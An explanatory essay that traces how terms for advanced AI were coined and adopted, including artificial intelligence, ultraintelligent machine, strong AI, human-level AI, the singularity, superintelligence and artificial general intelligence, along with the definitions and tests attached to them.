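# Naming advanced AI systems: how terms such as artificial general intelligence and superintelligence are coined, adopted and replaced

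## What a name for advanced AI has to do

Since the 1950s, people who build, study and govern computers have coined terms for machines more capable than the ones they had. "Artificial intelligence" (AI) was one such term before it became the name of a field and an industry. "Superintelligence" means AI that far exceeds humans in nearly all intellectual work. "Artificial general intelligence" (AGI), coined in 1997 and again around 2002, means AI with broad ability at about human level or above. "Transformative AI" means AI that changes the world a great deal, whether or not it resembles a person. In September 2026 the United States told its federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

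Some of these terms now appear in contracts and laws, where it matters whether a given system falls under them. People argue about that constantly, often using the same term to mean different things.

### Term, referent, definition and test

A term is a word or phrase, and its referent is the thing it names. A definition states what something must be like for the term to apply, and a test is a procedure for deciding whether a particular thing meets the definition. A definition that states its own test is called an operational definition. In the case of fever, the word "fever" is the term, the patient's overheated state is the referent, "a body temperature above the normal range" is the definition, and reading the thermometer is the test. If a hospital moves its cut-off by half a degree, it changes who counts as feverish without changing the word or anybody's temperature.

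In the history of AI, the idea, the term, the definition and the test have often appeared separately. In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing published a paper that clearly presents the idea of artificial intelligence but doesn't use the phrase, as Language Log's *The history of "artificial intelligence"* points out. Turing asked whether machines can think, and thought it dangerous to settle the question by looking at how people ordinarily use "machine" and "think". Instead of defining the words, he proposed a test in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Five years later, four American researchers supplied a term and a definition but no test.

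Names for advanced AI are also difficult because the systems they refer to usually do not exist yet. A parent can teach a child the word "dog" by pointing at dogs, but nobody can point at a machine that has not been built, so people have to rely on the definition. If it is loose, two people can agree on every fact about a system and still disagree about what to call it. AGI is an example. The glossary entry *What is AGI (Artificial General Intelligence)?*, from Stanford HAI, a university AI institute, defines it as a system with general ability, at human level or beyond, to learn, reason and apply knowledge across a wide range of tasks. The same entry warns that people mean different things by "human-level intelligence" and that no test is universally accepted.

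A test can also fail to measure what the definition describes. Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, uses vocabulary as an example. The number of words a child knows correlates with intelligence closely enough for testers to estimate one from the other. The designers of a language model fix its vocabulary in advance, so vocabulary size is not evidence of the model's intelligence. Roitblat's wider complaint is that nobody can infer how a system solved a problem from the fact that it solved it. A trick that works only on one test may earn the same score as a method that works everywhere. This does not matter if the definition covers only the behaviour tested, but it matters a good deal if the definition requires breadth, because the method is evidence of how the system would do on tasks that nobody tested.

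### Ability, breadth and effect

A name for advanced AI can describe how capable a system is, how broad its abilities are, or how much it changes the world. Most names mix these, usually with no indication of how much each counts.

Roitblat quotes two early statements with different emphases. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. He stressed ability, although "every" also implies breadth. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who wrote some of the first AI programs, had predicted that machines would handle a range of problems "coextensive with the range to which the human mind has been applied". A machine could meet that standard of breadth without being better than anyone at anything. Definitions by effect depend on what happens to an economy or a society, rather than on the machine's ability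 or breadth.

Suppose a company builds a program called Halden that designs catalysts for chemical reactions far better than any chemist alive. It can do nothing else, not even play noughts and crosses or answer an email. Fertiliser makers adopt its designs, the price of ammonia falls by nine-tenths, and farming changes on every continent. Halden is far above human level in ability, but its breadth is comparable to a pocket calculator's and its effect to the steam engine's. All three judgements are correct, so the answer to "how advanced is Halden?" depends on which measure the person answering has in mind.

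If the company locked Halden in a vault before anyone used it, its ability and breadth would stay the same, but it would have no effect. Effect therefore depends on owners, customers and regulators as well as on the machine. Observers can be sure of it only after it has happened, so it is an awkward basis for a rule that has to apply before release. Engineers can examine ability and breadth in a laboratory, but breadth has its own problem because someone has to choose the tasks and decide how many failures to allow.

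### Narrow and general AI

Narrow AI is AI for one task or a few, and Halden is an extreme case. The usual real example is chess. The most successful chess programs won by searching through a tree of moves and countermoves, although, as Roitblat recounts, writers such as Douglas Hofstadter had argued in the 1970s that winning would require general intelligence. John McCarthy, a founder of the field, observed in *The Dartmouth Workshop* (2006) that chess programs do not know that they are chess programs. They mainly represent positions on a board.

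According to Roitblat, researchers had mostly set general intelligence aside by the end of the 1960s to work on specific problems, and later on those with commercial value, such as finding cancer in radiology images. The contrast between narrow and general became useful when some people wanted to return to the older goal and needed to distinguish it from what everyone else was doing.

For a long time it was easy to tell whether an AI system was narrow or general, but in late 2026 it is harder. A single leading model can discuss almost any subject, write and repair software, and work for long stretches as an agent, often finishing programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. AI systems have also proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. This refutes Roitblat's claim that such models could not solve insight problems with no known answer, though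 the argument about tests still stands. The same models remain worse than people at some other work, an unevenness known as jagged ability. The word "narrow" plainly does not describe them, but whether "general" does depends on how many gaps a definition allows.

### How the field became "artificial intelligence"

In 1955 McCarthy, a young mathematician at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire, sought funding for a summer of work on intelligent machines. Marvin Minsky of Harvard, Nathaniel Rochester of IBM and Claude Shannon of Bell Laboratories, the founder of information theory, joined his application to the Rockefeller Foundation. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955) asked for ten people and two months. It started from the conjecture that every feature of intelligence can in principle be described so precisely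 that a machine can simulate it. Its topics included language, "neuron nets", self-improvement and creativity.

They also wrote a definition, which Grace Solomonoff quotes in *Ray Solomonoff and the Dartmouth Summer Research Project in Artificial Intelligence, 1956*. The problem was to get a machine to do things that people would call intelligent if a person did them. This defines intelligence as an ability, judged by outward behaviour alone. McCarthy held to that view. When the interviewer in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of John McCarthy* (2007) spoke of using computers to "imitate" intelligence, McCarthy objected to the verb. He said intelligence was the ability to do certain things, whether a human, a Martian or a mechanism did them.

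The subject already had several names. Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, called the study of feedback and control "cybernetics". Some people, such as Ray Solomonoff, used the word for thinking machines in general. Solomonoff, who later spent the whole summer at Dartmouth, wrote in 1950 that cybernetics had been his main interest for four or five years. "Automata studies" suggested the mathematical theory of abstract machines. Newell and Simon called their work "complex information processing".

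McCarthy had tried a modest label and regretted it. From 1952 he and Shannon collected papers for a book, which Shannon insisted on calling *Automata Studies*. According to the historian Pamela McCorduck, whom Artzi (2025) quotes in *The Relentlessness and Multiple Lives of AI*, Shannon thought any other phrase too flashy. Most of the papers they received were about automata in the narrow mathematical sense, and McCarthy found many of them pedestrian. So when he named the summer project, he wrote in *The Dartmouth Conference* (1987), he wanted "to nail the flag to the mast". In a review of the essay collection *The Question of Artificial Intelligence*, he wrote that he also wanted to escape association with cybernetics, whose concentration on analog feedback he thought misguided, and to avoid having either to accept Wiener as a guru or to argue with him.

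Solomonoff writes that McCarthy chose the name partly for its neutrality. It was neutral about method, though ambitious about the goal. "Cybernetics" and "automata studies" each tied the subject to a particular body of theory, while "artificial intelligence" named something to aim at. This probably helped the name last, even as McCarthy's own approach, logic, lost ground to statistics. *On AI vs/as cybernetics* quotes the machine-learning researcher Michael Jordan, who remarked in 2018 that Wiener's intellectual agenda had come to dominate under McCarthy's terminology.

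Most of this rests on McCarthy's memory. He said that the 1987 account came from recollection, without documents or interviews, and the 1955 proposal uses the phrase without explaining why it was chosen. It is also slightly uncertain whether he coined it. McCarthy told the Computer History Museum, "I had to call it something," but added that he had a vague feeling of having heard the phrase before and had never managed to trace it.

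Many of those who came to Dartmouth disliked the name. The historian Margaret Boden describes considerable disagreement over it at the meeting, where "machine intelligence" was one of the alternatives. Trenchard More, who attended for three weeks, said fifty years later that he had never liked either "artificial" or "intelligence". Newell and Simon kept their own label, "complex information processing", for some years. In a mid-1980s lecture, *Artificial Intelligence Current Status and Future Potential*, Simon said he might still prefer a different name to "artificial intelligence". He granted that "complex information processing" was bland compared with a name that linked the field to intelligence, and thought that was why "AI" had stuck.

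Herbert Simon grumbled about the phrase "artificial intelligence" in a footnote to *The Sciences of the Artificial* (1996), disclaiming responsibility for it and guessing, wrongly, that it came from MIT. His dictionary listed "sham" and "spurious" as synonyms of "artificial". His group had also used "simulation of cognitive processes", but the same dictionary listed "counterfeit" under "simulate". Simon concluded that it might be easier to cleanse "artificial intelligence" of these associations than to do without it.

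McCarthy thought the name itself had helped. In the 1987 account he recalled that when he and Minsky asked Jerome Wiesner of MIT for an AI laboratory in 1958, they met enthusiasm "rather than a blank stare". According to the Computer History Museum interview, however, Wiesner welcomed them because he had promised to support six graduate students in mathematics and did not know what to do with them. McCarthy also wrote that the organisations that resisted the name longest contributed little to the subject. Newell and Simon do not fit this claim well, since by his own account they were the furthest ahead in 1956. The name gave the subject an identity, but there is little evidence that it brought in money or results.

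### How to observe adoption

One person can coin a term, but adoption means that people other than its proposers use it. Evidence of adoption can be found in publications, company documents and statutes. There are enough research papers and news articles to count those that use the term each year, preferably as a share of everything published, since the total keeps growing. Securities filings and mission statements show which term a company uses when it chooses its words carefully. Statutes are few, but a single statutory definition can bind thousands of people who would never have chosen the term.

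In his review, McCarthy made an early proposal of this kind, suggesting that a historian could find out which approaches to AI were popular at different times by classifying and counting doctoral theses and papers from the field's main international conference. The same method works for words, though it can mislead in some ways.

Counting the uses of a term doesn't distinguish between its meanings. Uses of "artificial intelligence" in a 1960 paper and a 2020 paper are counted together, although the first paper may concern logic and the second statistics. Abbreviations are worse, because AGI also means adjusted gross income in American tax writing. Counts also miss people who work on the same thing under another name. A search for "artificial intelligence" in the late 1950s would miss Newell and Simon whenever they used their own label, and it would never find Turing's 1950 paper.

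Counts also don't show why people use a term. An article attacking it adds as much to the count as one promoting it. Artzi, drawing on the historian Stephanie Dick, notes that "AI" took over machine learning from outside, through funding initiatives and publicity, rather than because researchers in the field willingly adopted it. A count of their papers would show that they used the term, but not that they were reluctant to.

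Publication also does not prove that anyone read a paper. Around 1979 McCarthy asked a panel on the history of the field who had read Turing's paper early in their AI work, and the answers were negative. To study motives, McCarthy recommended consulting old grant applications, funders' memoranda and referees' reports, and making freedom-of-information requests. These records can show what people thought they were doing at the time. They matter most when people are told to use a term. If a government orders its agencies to adopt a new term, it will appear more often in agency documents whether or not any officials have been persuaded.

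## The names in use before AGI: ultraintelligent machines, strong AI, human-level AI and superintelligence

### Ultraintelligent machines

I. J. Good described machines that could design better machines before he called them "ultraintelligent". Good (1959) wrote in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* that once a machine was good enough at design, people could have it design a better one, and an "explosion" would clearly follow. He predicted that machines would then take over all the problems of science and technology, and nobody would need to work. He thought that whether this led to Utopia or to the extermination of the human race would depend on how the machines handled the problem, so it was important to give them the aim of serving humans.

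Good developed the idea of an ultraintelligent machine in talks in October 1962 and January 1963, and finished revising his paper on it in May 1964, according to a note of his that flyingpenguin's *Good 1964* reproduces. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. By his definition, such a machine would "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He chose this definition because designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. He called the result an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that people need ever make.

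Gizmodo is too generous in calling this a "simple and elegant proof". The first step follows from the definition, because "all" intellectual activities include machine design. But the definition compares the machine with "any man", one person at a time, and large teams design computers, so a machine could beat every individual designer and still make slower progress than the industry. The definition also doesn't guarantee that each improvement will be as easy to find as the last. And it is stricter than the argument requires, since a machine that surpassed people only at designing machines could also start the explosion.

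Good attached a condition to his "last invention" remark: the machine had to be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Vernor Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) quotes the remark with this condition. organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s* omits it, so the remark reads more like a promise than a warning.

Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. Nobody did, and "superintelligence" later replaced his term. Roitblat even introduces Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine as a definition of "superintelligence", a word Good's sentence doesn't contain. Good's term covered only machines far more intelligent than any human, so people still had no name for a machine that only matched human intelligence.

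### Strong AI

The philosopher John Searle introduced the term "strong AI" in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) to name a view he wanted to refute. Strong AI holds that "the appropriately programmed computer really is a mind", that it literally understands things, and that its program explains how people understand them. Searle contrasted this with "weak AI", the view that computers are a powerful tool for studying the mind, which he did not dispute.

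Searle's example was a program by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale that answered questions about simple stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. When asked whether the man ate the hamburger, the program could answer no, although the story doesn't say. Searle imagined himself in a locked room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules, in English, for matching Chinese symbols to one another by shape. He becomes so good at following the rules that nobody outside can tell his answers from those of a native speaker, but he still understands no Chinese. Searle argued that a computer following the same rules has nothing that he lacks, so it understands nothing either.

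Some researchers at Berkeley replied that the man is only part of a system, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules, do all the work in his head and leave the room, and there would still be no understanding. Both sides assume that the answers are perfect. Strong AI in Searle's sense therefore doesn't depend on ability. A program might have or lack a mind whether it can only discuss restaurants or can do everything a person does.

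Eighteen years later, another philosopher, Nick Bostrom (1998), used the term differently in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, to mean machines that can do what people can do. He denied that AI's stagnation in the 1970s and 1980s showed that "strong AI is dead and that superintelligent machines will never be built", explaining that the hardware of the time had been too weak for human-like performance. Hardware would be irrelevant if he had meant strong AI in Searle's sense, because Searle's argument applies to any program on a computer of any speed.

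Nobody seems to have announced the change, but the texts suggest how it happened. In the body of Searle's paper, strong AI is a claim about programs, but in the abstract it is an attempt "literally to create intentionality artificially" (intentionality is the mind's capacity to be about something), which made it the name of a project as well as a doctrine. Vinge then listed Searle's argument among those "against the practicality of machine sapience" and wrote that, if it was valid, superhuman machines might never arrive. He was treating an argument about understanding as a forecast about performance. The ordinary meaning of "strong" probably helped too, since a strong machine sounds like a powerful one.

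"Strong AI is impossible" can now mean that computers will never understand anything, or that they will never match human ability. A person can consistently believe the first claim and reject the second. Anyone who wanted to discuss what machines could do without first taking a position on whether they had minds was better off with a different term. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) lists "strong AI", "human-level AI" and "superintelligence" as related concepts that attract the same kind of disagreement as AGI.

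### Human-level AI and the employment test

"Human-level AI" was a natural choice because it compares what machines and people can do. John McCarthy used the phrase in the title of a 1996 lecture, *From Here to Human-Level AI*. The Stanford researcher Nils Nilsson used it for a goal that he thought the field had neglected. In *Eye on the Prize*, Nilsson (1995) described the field's move from general problem-solving to specialised "performance programs". He argued that the field was about to return to general programs, which would use the specialised ones as tools, much as people do.

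In 2005 Nilsson proposed replacing the Turing test with an "employment test" to tell whether the goal had been reached. Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis* quotes the passage. To pass, "AI programs must be able to perform the jobs ordinarily performed by humans". Progress would be measured by the fraction of those jobs that machines could do acceptably. Nilsson took his list of jobs from America's Job Bank, an employment listing, and his lecture slides included meeting planners, receptionists, financial examiners, computer programmers and housekeeping cleaners. Software alone could not pass, because cleaning requires hands or something that does the work of hands.

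This operational definition has an advantage over Turing's test, which a machine can pass by talking. It also gives a score between 0 and 1 instead of a pass or fail. Foresight Institute treats Steve Wozniak's coffee test, in which a robot has to make coffee in a house it has never seen, as a special case of the definition. MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013) ranks the definition as more demanding than the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's proposal that a robot should enrol at a university, take classes as people do and earn a degree.

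The score still depends on choices that Nilsson's short statement leaves open. If machines can do every office job and no manual ones, the fraction depends on how finely the list divides each kind of work and whether a job held by a million people counts for more than one held by a hundred. Someone also has to judge what counts as acceptable performance. The list goes out of date as occupations disappear and new ones form around work that machines do badly. The test concerns jobs that machines *can* do, so neither unemployment figures nor sales of AI products measure it directly.

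A harder problem is that "human-level" could mean the level of one ordinary person or of humans collectively. No one can do all the jobs that humans do. A receptionist who is also a competent financial examiner is unusual, and one who can also write operating systems and mend roofs is very rare. A machine that passed the whole employment test would have a far wider range than any person, yet Nilsson calls it "human-level". A machine could match one ordinary person by doing only a small fraction of the jobs on the list. Under either meaning, the term is a poor fit for a machine with jagged ability, which may be above the human level at some tasks and below it at others without matching it at any.

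The phrase "human-level" also did not distinguish narrow programs from the general kind that Nilsson wanted, since a program can play chess at human level. MIRI, an AI safety organisation, discussed his test in 2013 and treated "human-level AI" as another name for what it by then called AGI.

### The singularity

In a paper for a symposium sponsored by a NASA research centre in March 1993, Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, predicted that the technological means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He called this event "the Singularity", a point "where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

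Vinge cites an earlier use of the word "singularity". He quotes the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam's recollection of a conversation with John von Neumann about accelerating technology and an approaching "essential singularity" in human history. Vinge thought that von Neumann had ordinary progress in mind, but he himself considered superhuman intelligence essential to the singularity. Without it, he thought, there would only be a glut of technical riches.

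Vinge adopted Good's idea of a runaway process but not his hope that the machine would be docile. He wrote that an ultraintelligent machine would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. He also thought superhuman intelligence need not come from a machine in Good's sense, and listed four routes to it: computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent, large networks that "wake up" together with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain.

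The name "singularity" spread widely, but it doesn't work as a name for AI because it doesn't describe a kind of system. Its definition also depends partly on observers, because it requires their models to fail, and some people's models fail sooner than others'. By 2009 the word had acquired a narrower use. Bostrom (2009), in *Superintelligence*, applied "the singularity hypothesis" to a scenario in which an AI repeatedly improves itself, faster each time, until it is radically superintelligent within weeks or hours. Someone who doubted that scenario but still expected superhuman machines to arrive slowly would need another word for them.

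### Superintelligence

Vinge had already used the word "superintelligence" in 1993, but later writers adopted Bostrom's definition of it. In the first version of his paper, from December 1997, Bostrom (1997) defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". The fields he mentioned were social skills, general wisdom and creativity in science.

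The comparison is with the best human brains, so a system that outperforms most people, or even most experts, does not qualify. "Much smarter" requires a margin, so a machine that merely equalled the leading specialist in every subject would not be a superintelligence either. "Practically every field" requires breadth. This excludes Halden, the imaginary program that designs catalysts and does nothing else, and would also exclude a program that proved theorems beyond any mathematician but had no other talent. Bostrom's wording allows a few gaps, unlike Good's "all", but he did not specify how many gaps or how large a margin, and he supplied no test.

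Bostrom deliberately left open what a superintelligence is made of. It could be a digital computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue, so some people write "artificial superintelligence" when they mean only machines. Bostrom (1998) added in *FAQ*, an August post, that it need not be conscious. Someone who accepts Searle's argument can therefore agree that a superintelligence exists while insisting that it understands nothing. The definition also contains no condition about goals, danger or effect on the world.

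Organisations are a difficult case because some, such as NASA, can do things that no individual can. In the revised paper of October 1998, Bostrom ruled out companies and the scientific community on the grounds that they are not intellects and do much worse than a human brain in many fields. For example, no one can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

Speed also makes superintelligence hard to define. Vinge had distinguished "weak superhumanity", a human-equivalent mind running very fast, from a "strong" kind that thinks in better ways, and doubted that a thousand years of a dog's thinking would add up to any human insight. Bostrom used the same example to distinguish weak from strong superintelligence, and admitted that the distinction might not be clear-cut. Here "weak" and "strong" refer to kinds of ability and are unrelated to Searle's use of the words. It is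 debatable whether the weak kind meets Bostrom's main definition. A mind running a thousand times faster than a person's could finish a decade of research in a few days, but in the paper he describes it as having about the same abilities as a human brain.

His 2014 book, *Superintelligence*, dealt with both cases by dividing the term into three forms, which *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's guide to the relevant chapter, summarises. A speed superintelligence does what a human can do, only faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together, and is best at tasks that divide into parts. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot. Existing companies still do not qualify as collective superintelligences, because Bostrom required the collective's overall performance to vastly outstrip that of any *current*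 cognitive system across many very general domains, and existing companies are current systems. A million cooperating programs, each no cleverer than a person, could qualify if together they met that standard.

The general definition of superintelligence changed slightly over the years. In 2009 Bostrom wrote of a "general intelligence" far better than the best human brains in every "significant cognitive domain". His 2014 book, *Superintelligence*, defines it as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in "virtually all domains of interest". Under both wordings, someone has to decide which domains are significant or interesting, and the later one no longer uses the best human brains as the standard. In every version, superintelligence is far above human level across a broad range of domains.

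Bostrom used the term in an argument much like Good's. In his 1998 paper, he estimated that matching the brain would take between 10^14 and 10^17 operations per second, which supercomputers would reach between 2004 and 2024 if hardware kept improving at its usual pace. He argued that superintelligence would soon follow human-level AI, because AIs would help build better AIs and faster chips alone would speed them up. In a 2008 postscript, he explained that he had only been making the case for superintelligence by 2033, and he put its probability below one half.

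The book made the word widely known outside philosophy. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) reported that it was a *New York Times* best-seller, and AI companies later adopted the term. When President Donald Trump relabelled artificial intelligence "Super Intelligence" in September 2026, *'Super Intelligence'* (Croxton, 2026) explained in Defense One what the phrase had originally meant.

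Bostrom needed a second term for the starting point of his argument, a machine with roughly human abilities in every area, because such a machine is by definition not yet a superintelligence. In 1998 he called it "human-level AI", and by 2009 he was writing "human-level artificial general intelligence".

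## How "artificial general intelligence" was coined and spread

"Artificial general intelligence" was still a fairly new term when Bostrom wrote of "human-level artificial general intelligence" in 2009, and it had two separate origins. Mark Gubrud, of the University of Maryland's physics department, had used it in a 1997 paper about future weapons. Around 2002, a group of AI researchers who had never heard of Gubrud's paper came up with the same term while looking for a book title, and today's use of it comes from that book.

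### Gubrud's paper on future weapons

Gubrud (1997), in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, asked whether rival states could keep the peace once they had much faster ways of making weapons. He wrote it for a conference on molecular nanotechnology, the proposed use of microscopic machines called assemblers to build things molecule by molecule, including more assemblers. If two hostile countries had assemblers, and one began arming later than the other by the time assemblers take to copy themselves once, it would have about half as many weapons, so both would want to start first.

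AI was another route to the same danger. Gubrud argued that people had limited the pace of weapons development during the Cold War because they get tired, make mistakes and resist "being herded into senseless wars". Computers already did some of people's work, but nobody had "a general replacement for the human brain". A country with such a replacement could run its factories and armed forces without people, and a factory system that needs no people can in principle reproduce itself, as assemblers do.

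The argument depends on the word "general" because, if machines do nine-tenths of the work in an arms industry, the people who do the remaining tenth still limit how fast it can run. Gubrud therefore defined "advanced artificial general intelligence" broadly. The systems had to rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, acquire and reason with general knowledge, and be usable in essentially any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need a human mind. His examples ranged from running a mine to planning a battle. The systems did not have to be conscious or resemble a brain. The condition about complexity seems unnecessary, since a simpler machine that could do all the work would be just as dangerous.

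Gubrud expected AI to take "varied and unexpected forms" and to bypass human equivalence, an idea close to what people now call jagged ability.

Few AI researchers are likely to have read this, because Gubrud wrote for people interested in nanotechnology and arms control. He also wrote the term out in full each time and used it alongside "advanced artificial intelligence", so readers had no particular reason to pick it up as a name.

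### A book provisionally called "Real AI"

Ben Goertzel had privately used the phrase "real AI" for years to mean machines that think as broadly as people do. He took a doctorate in mathematics partly because computer science departments in the 1980s focused on narrow AI. In a MIRI interview, *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (Muehlhauser, 2013), he recalled that around 2002 he began to feel that opinion was about to shift. He and Cassio Pennachin, a software developer who had managed research at Goertzel's former company Webmind, began collecting chapters from researchers who still wanted to build general thinking machines. Goertzel said he wanted to encourage such work in general, but that a main goal was to make it easier to attract money and volunteers to his own projects.

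The provisional title was "Real AI", which implied that other people's AI was not real. Goertzel (2011) called this title too controversial in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, and he told Muehlhauser that narrow AI is also real AI in its own sense. He did some narrow AI work himself, and in AI Podcast's *Origin of the term AGI (Ben Goertzel)* he mentioned applying machine learning to genomics data and to the sentiment of chat messages.

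So Goertzel emailed friends for suggestions. They considered "broad AI", "wide AI" and "general AI" before Shane Legg, who had worked for Goertzel at Webmind in the late 1990s, proposed "artificial general intelligence". Legg explained his reasoning in Google DeepMind's *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025). Programs of the time each did one thing, such as playing poker or turning text into speech, and Goertzel wanted a name for the old dream of a machine that could do many. Legg suggested that if generality was the point, they could put "general" in the name. He also thought "AGI" was easy to say.

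Pei Wang, another former Webmind employee, preferred "general artificial intelligence", or GAI, because Chinese puts the words in that order. The others thought Americans would read the abbreviation as "gay", and that this would not work in US culture at the time.

The order of the words also affects the meaning. "Artificial general intelligence" can be read as an artificial version of what psychologists call general intelligence, an allusion that "general artificial intelligence" loses. Psychologists have found that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and many of them attribute this to a common factor called *g*, which IQ tests are supposed to measure. Goertzel says that Legg and the entrepreneur Peter Voss, who was writing a chapter for the book, liked this link with psychology, and Voss later gave the same explanation to the interviewer Seth Earley.

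The allusion to *g* brought with it a dispute over whether general intelligence exists. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* (2024) quotes the psychologist Alison Gopnik, who holds that there is no such thing as general intelligence, "artificial or natural", because different problems need different abilities and some of these are in tension. Even if *g* is real, it is a pattern among people, so it is not evidence that a machine that does well on one kind of test will do well on another.

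Nobody involved seems to have been enthusiastic about the term. Wang at first found it redundant because he thought AI should be general by definition. Emerj's *Putting the Horse Before the Cart* reports that he accepted it when he realised that most people in the field no longer believed this. Goertzel objected to every word, since he thought that "artificial" suggests a tool, that no real system is totally general, and that nobody has a clear idea of what intelligence is. He much preferred "synthetic intelligence", a favourite of his friend Joscha Bach, and thought "AGI" lacked the pizazz of "artificial life". He chose "AGI" because nobody had sent him anything better.

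Goertzel and Pennachin's *Artificial General Intelligence* came out at the end of 2006. Its publisher, Springer, dates the hardcover to 30 November 2006, the e-book to 17 January 2007 and the copyright to 2007. People who cite it as a 2007 book are following the copyright line. Goertzel and Voss both remember it coming out in 2005, which looks like a slip of memory. In its description of the book, Springer writes that this body of research had never had a name and that the editors "christen" it AGI.

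### Where the recollections differ

These accounts all rely on people's memories of the emails years later, and they do not quite agree on who thought of the term. Goertzel credited Legg alone in 2011 and again in 2013. On the AI Podcast, he said that it was either Legg or Voss and that both men might believe they had invented it. Legg remembers proposing it to Goertzel and does not mention Voss. Voss told Intel podcast host Camille Morhardt that he, Goertzel and Legg had settled on the title together in 2002, although the Lifeboat Foundation's biography, *Peter Voss*, gives 2001.

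Legg has the best claim to having suggested the title, since Goertzel's two earliest accounts name him and Goertzel gained nothing by crediting him. The three of them may still have chosen it together, as Voss says, after Legg suggested it. The disagreement over the year matters less, because the editors began compiling the book in 2001 and could have been looking for a title at any time in the following months.

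Goertzel has also given two accounts of how he learned of Gubrud's earlier use of the term. In 2011 he wrote that someone had brought the 1997 paper to his attention. On the AI Podcast he said that Gubrud had told him about it in person after the book was out. Both could be true. In the 2011 post Goertzel wrote that they first met at the second AGI conference, in 2010, but he later told Muehlhauser that it was at AGI-09, in Washington. The conferences began in 2008 and took place every year, so the second was in 2009 and the later account must be right.

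Goertzel now says he launched the term but did not coin it. The phrase seems obvious to him in hindsight, and he joked that he was waiting for a Russian who had published it in 1953 to turn up.

### Workshops, conferences and mailing lists

Goertzel did little to build a community around AGI until 2005, when he met Bruce Klein, a futurist whose main interest was human immortality. Goertzel persuaded Klein that building an AGI that could solve the biology of ageing was a very good way to pursue immortality, and asked for help raising money. Investors were not interested, so Klein concluded that he and Goertzel would first have to raise the profile of AGI in general, and proposed a meeting.

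The first AGI workshop took place in Bethesda, Maryland, in 2006. About 40 researchers attended, according to Wang's online introduction to the field, *Artificial General Intelligence* (2007). Admission was free, and Klein and Goertzel covered the costs from their own limited funds. Goertzel told Muehlhauser that he discovered there how many AI researchers had been working towards general intelligence in private because they feared for their reputations.

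Wang then introduced AGI to a seminar in Shanghai in June 2007. The first full conference took place at the University of Memphis in 2008, a journal followed in 2009, and the researchers also set up a society. Goertzel wrote to likely participants one by one and searched other conferences' websites for people to add to a mailing list. He and his colleagues also sent postcards to members of AAAI, the main American association for AI. He found that people who would never have submitted a paper on "AGI" might still accept an invitation to give a keynote.

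Goertzel also insisted that the AGI conferences favour no particular method, so a logician, a neuroscientist and a builder of neural networks could all attend without accepting one another's approach. Nilsson, McCarthy and others had written about human-level AI, but Goertzel chose not to build on their discussions because he thought they tied the goal to particular approaches. McCarthy had wanted the same kind of neutrality when he named the Dartmouth project in 1955.

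At this stage AGI was the name of a field. Wang and Goertzel's *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a 2012 book on the field's foundations, still describes AGI as a kind of research and development. Legg says that he meant it in that sense too, but that people online soon began asking "when will we have AGI?" That question makes sense only if AGI is something people could one day have. Predicting when a machine will arrive requires a more precise definition than naming a field does. Legg told Google DeepMind that it was perhaps a mistake not to have defined the term at the start. Gubrud had used it for a kind of machine from the beginning, and had defined it.

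jasmi.news' *agi (disambiguation)* also traces the term's early growth to online forums and futurist mailing lists. It quotes a 2011 paper in which Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, called AGI "the emerging term of art used to denote 'real' AI". They were explaining the new name with the title that Goertzel had thrown away. In the same year, Goertzel thought that the term was catching on both among scientists and in the futurist media.

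Mainstream AI researchers were slower to adopt the term. At about the time the AGI book was being prepared, Andrew Ng, a leading machine-learning researcher, helped to organise a workshop on the same goal at NeurIPS, the field's main conference. Nearly seventeen years later, Ng recalled in *Artificial General Intelligence: Hope or Hype?* that the workshop's subject was "human-level AI" and that AGI was a controversial topic at the time.

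### Laboratories and the press

Legg took the term into industry and is the most direct link between the email discussion of 2002 and a major laboratory. He co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010, and Google bought it four years later. He was talking about AGI when, in his words, people considered it the "lunatic fringe", and by 2025 his job title at Google DeepMind was chief AGI scientist.

OpenAI wrote the term AGI into its charter, which METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, dates to April 2018. The charter defines AGI by the economically valuable work a system can do. A company can drop a term from its advertising more easily than from a document that states its purpose. After 2018, it was hard to write about OpenAI's purpose without using the term.

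Prominent people outside the field were using the term before ChatGPT. In November 2019 the game programmer John Carmack announced in a post that he would work on "artificial general intelligence (AGI)" (quoted in Willison, 2019). He spelled out the term, which suggests that he did not expect every reader to know the abbreviation.

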